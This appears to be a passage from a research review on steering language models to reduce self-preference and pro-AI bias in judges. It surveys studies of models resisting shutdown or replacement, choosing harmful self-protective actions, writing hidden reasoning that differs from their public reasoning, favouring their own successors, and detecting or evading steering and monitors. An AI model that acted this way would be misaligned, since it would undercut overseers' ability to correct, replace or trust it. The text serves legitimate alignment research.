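For self-preference, a developer could use such a classifier to send doubtful verdicts to a different judge and keep the rest. That would avoid the main problem with the Llama vectors, which changed good verdicts along with bad ones. The classifier would need training on self-preference, since none of the seven cues involves a judge's own text. It would also need reliable labels for which verdicts were unfair. The low human agreement on Llama's supposedly biased votes shows how hard those labels are to get.

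### Larger and newer judges

Nobody seems to have repeated the self-preference experiments on a larger or newer judge. The researchers saw a similar preference in DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger than Llama, but lacked the computing power to study it further. Xu and colleagues found the same general activation pattern in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, but their detailed steering results also come from Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the evidence on steering judges therefore comes from one model with 8 billion parameters.

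Results from that model may not predict what happens in larger ones. In Xu and colleagues' tests, unfavorable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.85 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.36 in GPT-4.1. In the Qwen models that Roytburg and colleagues tested, self-preference instead grew with size. The direction of the bias also differs between judges. On multiple-choice exam questions, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 19.3 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama-3.2-3B chose its own 12.6 points less often.

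A vector from one judge might be partly effective in another. *Opening LLM Judges* reports that length directions taken from one judge also shifted another judge's scores. When Xu and colleagues mapped the activations of their three open models into a common space, the bias directions had cosine similarities of 0.47 to 0.62 between models, compared with more than 0.91 within the same model. They expect a correction built for one model to work on another, but less well.

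## Judgments about AI risk, oversight and the model's own replacement

No published experiment seems to have dampened a self direction while a model judged AI risk, oversight or policy. Researchers have steered models that judge and score texts, but a vector that changes which summary a model prefers may have no effect on how much human checking it recommends for an AI system. The available evidence is indirect: researchers have steered models' answers about shutdown, trained models to hold particular views of what they are, and steered what models say about being conscious.

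### Steering answers about shutdown

Davaripour's test on Qwen3.5-0.8B comes closest, because he used the same kind of question for the model and for another process. He computed the vector from twelve scenarios in which the model faces shutdown and twelve in which another process does, weighting both groups equally. In the later tests, his detector correctly flagged 123 prompts on which the model answered in favor of keeping the process running. Steering changed the answer to accepting shutdown on 4 of the 53 prompts about the model and on none of the 70 about another process. If the four changes had fallen at random among the 123 prompts, all four would have been on prompts about the model only about 3% of the time.

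This is weak evidence of an effect specific to the self. In all four cases, the model already accepted shutdown when the two answers appeared in the opposite order, so steering never overturned a preference the model held in both orders. The procedure also tried up to five steering strengths on each prompt and kept the first that worked. Davaripour says a fair comparison needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. A random vector with five attempts might also have changed a few inconsistent answers.

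Other methods have larger effects on answers about survival. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports two sets of results in which its method lowered the average probability of the survival-instinct answer, from 0.44 to 0.12 and from 0.91 to 0.33. Contrastive activation addition lowered it to 0.23 and 0.37 in the same two sets. Each steered figure is the result at the better of two steering strengths. But a vector that controls these answers may represent much more than the self. *OPIUM* (2026) uses survival instinct and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) as test cases because steering them strongly affects whether a model refuses harmful requests.

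Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, applied Anthropic's persona-vector procedure to self-preservation. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a model under threat can either act ethically and risk being shut down or protect itself by harming others. Activations extended further along the vector when models made the harmful choice, and they report that steering with the vector changed this behavior. Because the harmful choice also breaks rules and hurts people, a vector for evil behavior in general could produce the same correlation.

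Another problem with their benchmark is that it treats a model's hidden thoughts as the guide to its real behavior. They told each model to write one line of thought for users and another that nobody would see, but a model asked to write a secret thought may simply write what it expects one to contain. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones, while a 30-billion-parameter thinking version of Qwen3 went the other way, from 25.3% to 1.3%.

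### Other reasons to avoid shutdown

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that role-play and instruction-following could still explain the self-preserving behavior in the studies it reviews. In one of them, Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in crises where a harmful act was the only option that preserved the model's goal, so choosing that act may reflect an attempt to solve the problem as posed.

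*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) cites earlier work with a simpler explanation, that models resist shutdown because they can't finish their tasks afterward. This doesn't require a self-image, and a model trained to complete tasks might also resist losing a database it needs. If this explanation is right, dampening a self direction would leave most of the resistance in place.

The upgrade experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, in which models often defended whichever system they were, also suggests that identity matters. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B-Instruct that its successor was a fine-tuned version of itself, reversals fell by 8.7 percentage points from 76.6%. Reversals rose by 4.8 points when the researchers told it that they would also ask a competitor and compare the answers. The drop was larger in the thinking version of the model, at 16.5 points, but that version's baseline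 varied by almost as much between runs.

Migliarini and colleagues also ran a version with real model names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials. It recommended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. The researchers can't tell whether this preference comes from knowledge about product families or from deliberate training.

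Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, even ones with lower scores, in 51% to 100% of trials. Its very low rate of reversals may reflect deference more than good judgment. Dampening a self direction in such a model could make it even more likely to recommend a worse system, so tests of any correction must include cases where the model should stay in service.

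### Training a model on what "I" means

Hao and Ho provide the best evidence that a model's view of itself can cause preferences. They took five open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, and trained a separate copy of each to hold one of five self-concepts, in which "I" refers to the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the goal it pursues, or its preferences.

The training set for each self-concept contained 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks what the model is and the model answers. The answers state what "I" refers to, what counts as the same self, and when that self ends. Another model checked that no dialogue contained a wish, an intention, a value judgment or a claim to be conscious.

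The researchers then showed each copy proposals that would each end one of these five things and keep the other four. For example, a maintainer might propose to replace the weights and delete every copy of the old ones. Performance would stay the same under every proposal, so the model had no practical reason to object. In another test, the maintainer proposed to shut down the model and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated system. The table gives averages over the five models.

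| What "I" refers to | Change in how often the model rejects ending it | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added self-concept | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 13% |

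The self-concept shifted the copies' resistance toward changes to the thing they identified with and away from other changes, rather than making them more resistant in general. Of the 20 averages for things a copy did *not* identify with, 14 fell. Copies that identified with the model family rejected the other four changes 17 to 35 points less often than before.

The effect extended to approving duplicates of the model. Versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once approved a pointless duplicate of their own deployment 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 15% before this training. When asked to set up a successor, versions that identified with the family, the goal or the preferences trained it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, compared with 4% without the added self-concept.

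These results support a causal claim, because Hao and Ho changed only the self-description and the choices changed with it. The study does not show that a single direction carries the self-concept, because it did not examine activations. A model could also infer its answer from having learned that it ends when its weights disappear and that ending someone is bad. That inference could draw on many parts of the network.

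The experiment is also limited because the researchers trained each copy only once, with a small adapter, and measured only choices between listed options. They did not ask the models to rate AI as a field, and a model whose answers favor preserving its weights may not favor other AI systems or AI jobs.

### Why several selves complicate dampening

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for "I am my weights" and dampens it in a copy that identifies with its weights. If the correction undoes the training completely, the model will reject deletion of the weights 45 points less often. But it will also become less willing to let an identical deployment take over, with acceptance falling from 74% to 47%, because it had accepted the shutdown in the belief that it would survive in the other deployment.

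Dampening one self-concept may also increase a model's resistance to other changes. If identifying with the model family lowers that resistance by 17 to 35 points, removing the identification should raise it again. A developer who tested only questions about retiring the family would see an improvement and miss the added resistance to changing the model's goal.

The right representation to dampen also depends on the question. A vector built from a model's recognition of its own text might represent a writing style, while a question about replacement could concern the running process or the product line. Gemini's support for its own successor would be consistent with a sense of self that includes the whole model family, and dampening a representation of the individual model might leave that support intact.

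A model that hasn't been trained on a particular self-concept may use several and switch between them depending on how the prompt is worded. A researcher should build a vector for each of the five referents and test it on the questions about all five. Equal effects across all the questions would favor a shared self-image direction. If each vector worked only on the questions about its own referent, the model would have no single self-concept that steering could dampen.

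### Models that claim to be conscious

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues trained models to claim that they are conscious, whereas Hao and Ho varied what "I" refers to in the self-description. According to Hao and Ho's summary, this training alone changed a set of related preferences in a variety of models, including those about shutdown, deletion of weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy.

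Monitoring is a form of oversight, so this is the closest evidence that a self-description affects judgments about how people should control AI. The preferences also changed together. This could be because one internal representation controls them all, or because the models learned from fiction and philosophy that conscious beings dislike being watched, altered or killed. The result is therefore a reason to look for a shared direction, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

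In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) did intervene on activations. They first told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding the output back into the process, without mentioning consciousness. After this prompt, seven models from three companies reported subjective experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Six almost never did so after writing about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or with no preparation. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported experience in every trial without preparation.

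They then steered Llama 3.3 70B with features that a sparse autoencoder had linked to deception and role-play. In each trial, they chose two to four of these features at random, suppressed or amplified them together, and asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of the 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16% of the 50 with them amplified. Neither intervention produced claims of consciousness after the control prompts, so the steering did not simply make the model answer "yes".

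Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, whereas many people would have expected it to be role-playing when it claims to be conscious. As evidence, they report that the model scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. That gap could come partly from amplification making the answers worse, so it doesn't establish that suppression makes the model more honest than usual.

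Šekrst argues that both the claims and the denials come from post-training, during which nobody checks the model's internal states. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that the steering partly loosened the trained denials, although the same steering had little effect on whether the model produced violent or sexual content. They also say that a model could describe experiences by imitating human writing without representing this as role-play.

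Berg and colleagues' result is useful for dampening because it shows that features with no obvious connection to the self can greatly change how a model describes itself. They did not test whether the steered model resisted shutdown or rated AI more favorably. A further experiment could combine their steering with questions like those of Chua and colleagues. If claims of consciousness and resistance to monitoring rose together, a common mechanism would be more likely. If only the claims of consciousness rose, the result would resemble the risk-taking experiments, in which vectors often changed self-reports without changing choices.

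### The training-text explanation

A model might favor AI because its training text is favorable to AI. Articles about careers and investments often describe AI as a growing, well-paid field, and a model that learned from them would give higher salary estimates for AI jobs even if it had no representation of itself. In that case, dampening the model's self-representation would have little effect on its estimates.

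Trabelsi and colleagues give this as one possible origin of the bias they measured. They also suggest that system prompts and preference training, which make the model an AI assistant, could strengthen the bias, and that model-written text could reinforce it by entering later training sets. They tested none of these explanations.

The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues shows that text about AI can have effects that last through post-training. They trained some models on extra stories about AI, and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. When told that it was an AI assistant, the model trained on the filtered text chose the misaligned action in 31% of test questions, compared with 45% for the model trained on the full text. After identical post-training and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on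 extra stories of well-behaved AI chose it in 9% of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

But these questions measure how a model acts as an AI, not how highly it rates AI. They also show that the two explanations can overlap, because a model may get its self-image from text about AI. Dampening the self-image could then still reduce the bias, even though the text was the original cause. The training-text explanation rules out this remedy only if the praise affects the judgment without going through the self-image.

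The explanations lead to different predictions about risk. Training text often describes AI as both a promising business and a serious danger. A model that repeats its training text should therefore overestimate AI salaries and give high estimates of AI risk. A model that favors itself should also overestimate salaries, but give low estimates of risk. Trabelsi and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Bojic and colleagues, in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people toward artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities). This result fits self-favoring slightly better, though post-training for a cheerful tone could also produce it.

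Two inexpensive tests would help separate the explanations. A researcher could give the salary questions to models before post-training, when they have no Assistant persona and, in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, could not recognize their own text. A bias of the same size in these models would count strongly against the self-image explanation. The researcher could also give the same questions to the models that Tice and colleagues released, which were trained with and without text about AI. If the bias came from the training text, it should be smaller in the model trained on little text about AI.

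### Designing the missing experiment

The main experiment would extend the matched prompts from the benefits example. Each question would have three versions: one about the model itself, one about another company's AI and one about a non-AI technology. Each prompt would tell the model which system it is. Here are some possible questions.

| Subject | Question | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
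| Performance | What share of these 500 scanned invoices will the system read correctly? | Each system's real score on the invoices |
| Risk | How likely is a recall of this medical device within two years? | Public recall records, for other AI and non-AI devices only |
| Oversight | The system makes 3 errors in 1,000 decisions. How many should a person check? | The answers in the other two versions |
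| Replacement | Should a system with these scores replace the one in service? | Which system has the better scores |

The performance question matters most because it has a true answer for the model itself. Suppose the model, a rival and an older scanning program each read 80% of the invoices correctly. If the model predicts 92% for itself, 88% for the rival and 81% for the older program, its errors are 12, 8 and 1 points. The *self gap* is then 12 − 8 = 4 points, and the *AI gap* is 8 − 1 = 7 points.

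Researchers should check a self direction in a model whose self-concept is known before testing it on these questions. Hao and Ho plan to release their trained copies. Subtracting the original model's average activations from a copy's, on the same prompts, would give a candidate vector for that copy's self-concept. If subtracting the "weights" vector did not reduce the "weights" copy's resistance to deletion, there would be little reason to expect the method to work on a subtler bias.

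The researcher would next test the self directions described earlier, along with a vector for praise of AI. The praise vector could come from pairs of articles that describe the same AI product in glowing and neutral terms, written in the third person so that the contrast doesn't involve the self. If steering with the self direction fails to close the AI gap but steering with the praise vector closes it, then steering can change these judgments, and the self direction is probably the wrong target.

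Researchers should test every vector at about five strengths in both directions, alongside at least 100 random vectors. They should choose the strength on separate questions and keep it fixed, since choosing it again for each prompt gives a vector several chances to succeed. Davaripour's check on valid answers is also worth copying. He accepted a change only if the combined probability of the two permitted answers was still at least 0.5 and had fallen by no more than 0.02.

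The experiment needs many questions, because the effects could be small. Suppose the researcher scores opinions from 0 to 10, and the effect of steering on the self gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting an average change of half a point in 80% of experiments would require

n = (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 125

sets of matched questions, where 2.8 is the standard constant for a 5% significance threshold. Detecting a change of a quarter of a point would require about 500.

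### What each explanation predicts

The next table shows how dampening a self direction should change the errors in the invoice example. The figures assume that each explanation is entirely correct and that the correction works perfectly.

| Explanation | Error for itself | Error for the rival AI | Error for the older program | Self gap | AI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 12 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
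| The model favors only itself, and general praise of AI explains the rest | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| The model favors all AI because it counts itself as AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training text praises AI and this model by name | 12 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The vector makes every estimate lower | 6 | 2 | −5 | 4 | 7 |

The vector in the last row cuts both errors for AI systems by 6 points but leaves the gaps unchanged. As with the clerks in the benefits example, the estimate for the older program shows that the vector has only made the model harsher.

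Finding that no self direction changes the gaps would support the training-text explanation only if the same directions had worked in Hao and Ho's copies and the praise vector had closed the AI gap. Otherwise, the researcher may have failed to find the right direction. If random vectors reduce the gaps as much as the self direction does, the steering is probably just disrupting the judgment.

Questions about replacement need two further variations, because the model might be protecting its task or playing the role in the prompt. First, the researcher can vary whether the work is finished. If the model resists replacement only while work remains, and resists losing other necessary tools just as much, it is more likely to be protecting the task. Second, the researcher can tell the model that it is a rival company's system. If the model is playing a role, it should defend whichever system the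 prompt names about equally. If it has a self-image tied to its real identity, it should defend the system more strongly when the prompt uses its own name, and dampening the self direction should remove the difference.

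## Side effects, and when another remedy does better

Even a vector that passed every test described so far would have side effects. The judge could lose general ability, get worse on some questions while improving on others, or deny writing a text that it wrote. Other remedies have drawbacks too, but several don't need access to the model's activations.

### Loss of general ability

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with three other remedies for social bias in Mistral 7B, a small open model. It used BBQ, a set of questions that a model can get wrong by relying on stereotypes. In one question, police stop a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the model is asked who was driving. The model picked David Li without steering, but with steering it correctly replied that it couldn't answer.

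The researchers built a vector for each of eight types of bias, such as age or nationality, using 300 pairs of prompts per vector. The other remedies were a prompt that asked for fair answers, fine-tuning on the same questions, and Self-Debias, in which the model writes several answers and checks each one for bias. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The BBQ figures are averages over the eight types of bias.

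| Remedy | BBQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 46.8 |
| Prompt | 61.1 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 27.3 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 41.0 |

Steering improved the BBQ score the most and lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points, the smallest drop among the four methods. But MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, and the steered model lost about 15% of its margin over guessing. The fine-tuned model scored barely above guessing, which suggests that this training run badly damaged it, not that fine-tuning always does. The one-sentence request for fairness lowered the score by 16 points, perhaps because the model declined questions it could have answered. A single sentence is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge.

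Side effects can vary widely even between models of similar size. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B against four families of bias and tested general ability on 25 benchmarks. Steering reduced the biases by 26% to 32%. Llama lost less than one point on average on these benchmarks, but Qwen's losses depended on which bias the steering targeted.

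| Bias | Example | Steering in Qwen | Change in Qwen's general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | An irrelevant number shifts an estimate | Strength 3.0 at layer 0 | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | The order of two products changes the choice | Strength 3.0 at layer 0 | −10.8 points |
| Social | A stereotype fills a gap in the facts | Strength 0.4 at layer 10 | −0.3 points |
| Response | The model picks the first option listed | Strength 0.3 at layer 10 | −1.1 points |

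Comparing two texts is much like the task in the second row, so steering a judge that does this could lower its score by almost nothing or by more than ten points, depending on the model. As with persona vectors, a developer has to measure the loss in the specific model.

The benefit also depends little on which vector is used. Random directions reduced the biases almost as much as those Huang and colleagues computed, which did better by only 1.6%. A vector built for one family of bias worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, which would also make it less capable.

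Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers should repeat their safety tests with the vector in place.

### Questions that move the wrong way

An average improvement can hide many questions on which steering makes the bias worse. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for such cases in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured

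m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the intended behavior, y⁻ is the opposite answer, and a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. Steering should raise m. On about a third of the questions it lowered m instead, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

A lower m doesn't always change the answer. If m falls from 4 to 3, the model still prefers y⁺. But when the model only slightly prefers y⁺, a small drop can reverse a correct verdict.

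Averaging can produce this problem by itself. Suppose three pairs of activations differ by (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−1, 2). Their average is about (1.67, 0.67). The dot product of this average with the third difference is about −0.33, so steering along the average moves the third case slightly away from where it should go.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better and misfired less often on sets of pairs whose differences pointed in similar directions. A developer can check this beforehand by measuring the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. Vectors built from 5 to 30 random pairs varied a great deal from one sample to the next, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. A developer may struggle to collect 200 clearly undeserved votes by a judge for its own text.

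*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests further causes, including that different inputs need different steering strengths. Suppose a judge overrates its own text by 1 point on one question and by 4 points on another, and steering lowers both scores by 2.5. The average bias is now zero, but the judge underrates its text by 1.5 points on the first question and still overrates it by 1.5 on the second.

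A vector can also improve a model's score on one test and lower it on another. In experiments by Siddique and colleagues, the vector for religious bias raised the BBQ score from 51.2 to 58.0 but lowered the score on StereoSet, a different test of stereotypes, from 87.6 to 83.5.

### Denying authorship

Steering along a self direction can make a model give false answers about itself. When Ackerman and Panickssery subtracted their self-recognition vector, Llama denied writing texts that it had written. If an editor asks a judge steered this way to compare two summaries, and then asks whether it wrote either of them, it will probably say no, even if it did. The steering makes the verdict fairer, but it also hides a conflict of interest that the editor may be trying to check for.

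This isn't a problem for a judge that only replies "A" or "B". If the judge also talks to people, the developer can limit steering to when it forms the verdict. But a model normally stores its computations for earlier text and reuses them, so they still reflect the steering after the vector is turned off. It's safer to reprocess the conversation without steering before asking the model anything about authorship. It's even better to record who wrote each text somewhere outside the model and answer from that record.

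Other self directions could cause other false statements. Steering away from the Assistant persona, for example, led models to claim human names and careers.

### A bias that a later test misses

Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the cause of the bias remains. The vector may also offset the bias rather than remove it. Suppose a judge adds 2 points to any text it recognizes as its own, and its own texts are usually friendly. A vector that takes 2 points off every friendly text would close the gap on the developer's test. But when the judge later compares terse technical answers, the vector would have no effect and the full 2-point bias would return, which the original test would not detect.

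Steering can also disable a monitor. Xu and colleagues predicted unfair scores from the projections of Llama's activations onto bias directions. If a developer removes or resets one of these projections, the monitor can no longer use it to predict unfair scores. Reading the activations before the layer where steering starts would preserve the signal.

A third danger is that someone runs the model without the vector. Another team might download the same weights, or train on the model's unsteered verdicts, while relying on a fairness report that describes the steered version. Developers should therefore publish results with and without steering.

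### Whether the model notices

Tests of a steered judge usually assume that the model can't detect the steering. In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, checked this in Claude models by injecting a vector for a concept and asking the models whether they noticed an injected thought. *Steering Awareness* summarizes the results as showing that the models detected the vectors unreliably.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), open models also detect injected vectors at moderate rates, and they never report one when none was injected. This ability comes from post-training and is absent in base models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) studied two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Its title suggests that a model can detect an injection without knowing what it contained.

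Training can make models detect injected vectors much more reliably. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Before training, the models reported at most 8.1% of the injected vectors. Afterward, they reported between 43.3% and 95.5%, still with no false alarms.

The paper also derives how easily an ideal detector could notice a vector:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

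SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another. At steering strength α, a vector of length 1 then has an SNR of α/2 along the first and 2α along the second. Steering along a self direction should therefore be harder to detect if ordinary texts already differ a lot along it. Detection also depended on strength in one fine-tuned model, where the detection rate was near zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

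Yes-or-no questions about whether a model detects an injected thought need a control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five strengths, then compared its answers to those questions with its answers to unrelated ones such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" If steering makes "yes" more likely for both, the model hasn't detected anything. The paper concludes that the yes-or-no test is unreliable in small models for this reason.

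None of these experiments steered a judge or used a self direction, but they suggest that a judge might detect the steering vector. It might then mention the vector in its reasons or behave differently from how it would in normal use, which would make the test results misleading. Stopping the steering before the verdict may not prevent detection, since *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect concepts injected earlier in their context.

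Noticing the vector probably won't help the judge resist it. The models trained to detect steering were 4 to 25 percentage points more likely than before the training to give the wrong answer that a vector pushed them toward. Detection could still help an outside auditor, who could ask a model whether someone is secretly steering it.

### Hiding who wrote the text

If a judge favors a text because it recognizes its own writing, a developer can disguise the writing instead of changing the judge. Mahbub and Feng did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) by replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, so the researchers knew which answer was right.

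The table shows results for four of the nine judges. The middle column covers only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. The last column also includes cases where the judge's own answer was the right one.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | −0.26% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | +2.34% |
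| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | +2.33% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | +0.05% |

Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges. The largest gain was 5.35%, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest loss was 2.80%, for DeepSeek-V3. These changes are small. The steering vectors did more damage in the experiment on Llama's summaries, where they reversed about half or more of its deserved votes for itself, but the tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison.

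The synonyms might have worked by making the answers worse. To test this, Mahbub and Feng had the judges evaluate the same altered answers when another model had written them, and the verdicts changed much less. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality.

The researchers also tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style, but self-preference rose. With style no longer a clue, the judges apparently favored the answer they agreed with, which was usually their own. Steering with a self-recognition vector probably has the same limit, because a judge that didn't recognize its own answer would still tend to agree with it.

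For questions about replacement, hiding authorship means calling the candidates "System A" and "System B" and asking the model to choose as an outside arbiter. This is the third role in Migliarini and colleagues' upgrade experiment. Hiding the label is harder when the model is judging AI as a field. Whether a job involves AI is relevant to its pay, so removing that fact would make a pay estimate worse.

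### Using another judge

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to have a different model evaluate the judge's own answers. Mahbub and Feng recommend this, along with a majority vote among several judges.

A rough calculation shows the difference. When Kimi-K2's own answer is wrong, it picks the right one 29% of the time. Suppose it votes with two outside judges that are each right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when both outsiders are, or when one of them and Kimi-K2 are:

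0.64 + 0.32 × 0.29 ≈ 0.73

Swapping synonyms would raise this only to 0.74, while replacing Kimi-K2 with a third outside judge would raise it to 0.90. Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from replacing Kimi-K2 would be smaller, but probably still larger than the gain from swapping synonyms.

Developers still have to choose the replacement with care. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every model's answers to 100 instructions from 0 to 10, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. They then calculated

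β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders. The baseline ρ₀ is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when neither answer is its own. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the model with the strongest self-preference, β = 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, β = 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it marked its own answers down.

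Yang and colleagues also checked how often each judge picked the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Only three of the 20 judges (DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok-4-Fast and Kimi-Linear-48B) picked it at least 80% of the time and had a β between −0.08 and 0.08.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model in most of the steering experiments on judges, had a β of −0.060. It chose its own answer in both orders in only about 21 of 1,050 pairs, so the figure depends on few verdicts. Using their control, Roytburg and colleagues had found a bias of 6.8 percentage points in the model's favor, also on AlpacaEval instructions. If two careful measurements give the bias opposite signs, a developer can't know whether to add or subtract the vector.

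An outside judge may also share the original judge's preference for model-written text. Yang and colleagues could not fully separate self-preference from a preference for related models.

### Splitting the verdict into parts

When a developer has to keep the same judge, a more structured prompt may help. Yang and colleagues made the judge choose between the two answers five times, once each for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority as its verdict. The idea is that a familiar style can sway a general impression more easily than five specific comparisons.

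In four models with a strong self-preference, this method reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, where the bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three must have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict worked less well and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

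Part of the reduction could come from less consistent verdicts. Both ρ and ρ₀ count only the choices that stay the same in both orders. If the longer prompt made half of these choices depend on the order, both rates would halve, and so would β, even though the judge was no fairer. The judges remained good at recognizing clearly better answers, but inconsistency would show up mainly in close comparisons.

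Simply asking a model to be fair has less predictable effects. In tests by Huang and colleagues, prompts against bias greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option but made judgment biases slightly worse. A developer should therefore test the prompt on the same kind of question that the judge will answer.

### Steering the writer instead of the judge

Steering can also help a judge without changing the judge's activations. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) proposed JUSSA, a method in which a steered copy of the model under test writes a more honest alternative to the model's original reply. An unsteered judge then sees both replies and scores the original.

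They trained the steering vector v on a single example, with one prompt that invites an honest reply and another that invites a dishonest one. Training minimized

L(v) = −Σ log P(yₖ₊₁ | y₁ … yₖ, x, v)

where x is the dishonest prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the honest reply. The vector therefore made the honest reply more likely even after a prompt that invited the opposite.

In the first experiment, Gemma 2 2B commented on 300 poems. One prompt asked it to answer objectively, and the other said the user really liked the poem. GPT-4.1-nano scored each comment for flattery from 1 to 10.

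| What the judge saw | Average score, objective prompt | Average score, flattering prompt | Flattering prompt's comment scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment | 1.57 | 2.46 | 42.3% |
| One comment and its steered alternative | 3.53 | 6.00 | 76.7% |
| Both unsteered comments together | 3.22 | 4.65 | 88.7% |

Showing the judge the alternative comment made flattery much easier to detect. It also more than doubled the scores of the objective comments, so a developer who flags every comment above a fixed score would have to raise the threshold. Seeing *any* second comment might make the judge more critical, so an alternative from the unsteered model would be a useful control.

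A second experiment covered 13 kinds of manipulation, including replies that subtly promote AI assistance as the best solution. With the steered alternatives, both judges, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave these replies nearly double the manipulation scores. The vector came from an example about false credentials, so its effect extended beyond the behavior it was trained on.

This test is closer to pro-AI bias than most steering experiments, but the model had been prompted to manipulate the user. A model that sincerely overrates AI might give the same advice with or without the honesty vector, so a vector for favoring AI would suit this bias better. JUSSA's main advantage is that a poor vector produces a poor alternative response, which the judge can ignore, rather than a wrong verdict.

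### Fine-tuning and correcting the output

Fine-tuning damaged Llama's correct verdicts on summaries less than steering did, but in the experiment on social bias it nearly destroyed Mistral's general ability. Its side effects therefore depend heavily on the training data and settings. Chen and colleagues also find that a judge's post-training data can reduce its self-preference.

Developers can adjust the strength of fine-tuning much as they adjust α. If training produced a change ΔW to the weights W, the model can use

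W′ = W + s·ΔW

with s between 0 and 1. *Steering Awareness* tried this on Gemma 2 9B, whose MMLU score had fallen from 73.9% to 51.1% after it learned to detect injected vectors. With s = 0.7, the score recovered to 67.0%, while the detection rate fell from 95% to 77%. The same adjustment could limit the cost of training a fairer judge.

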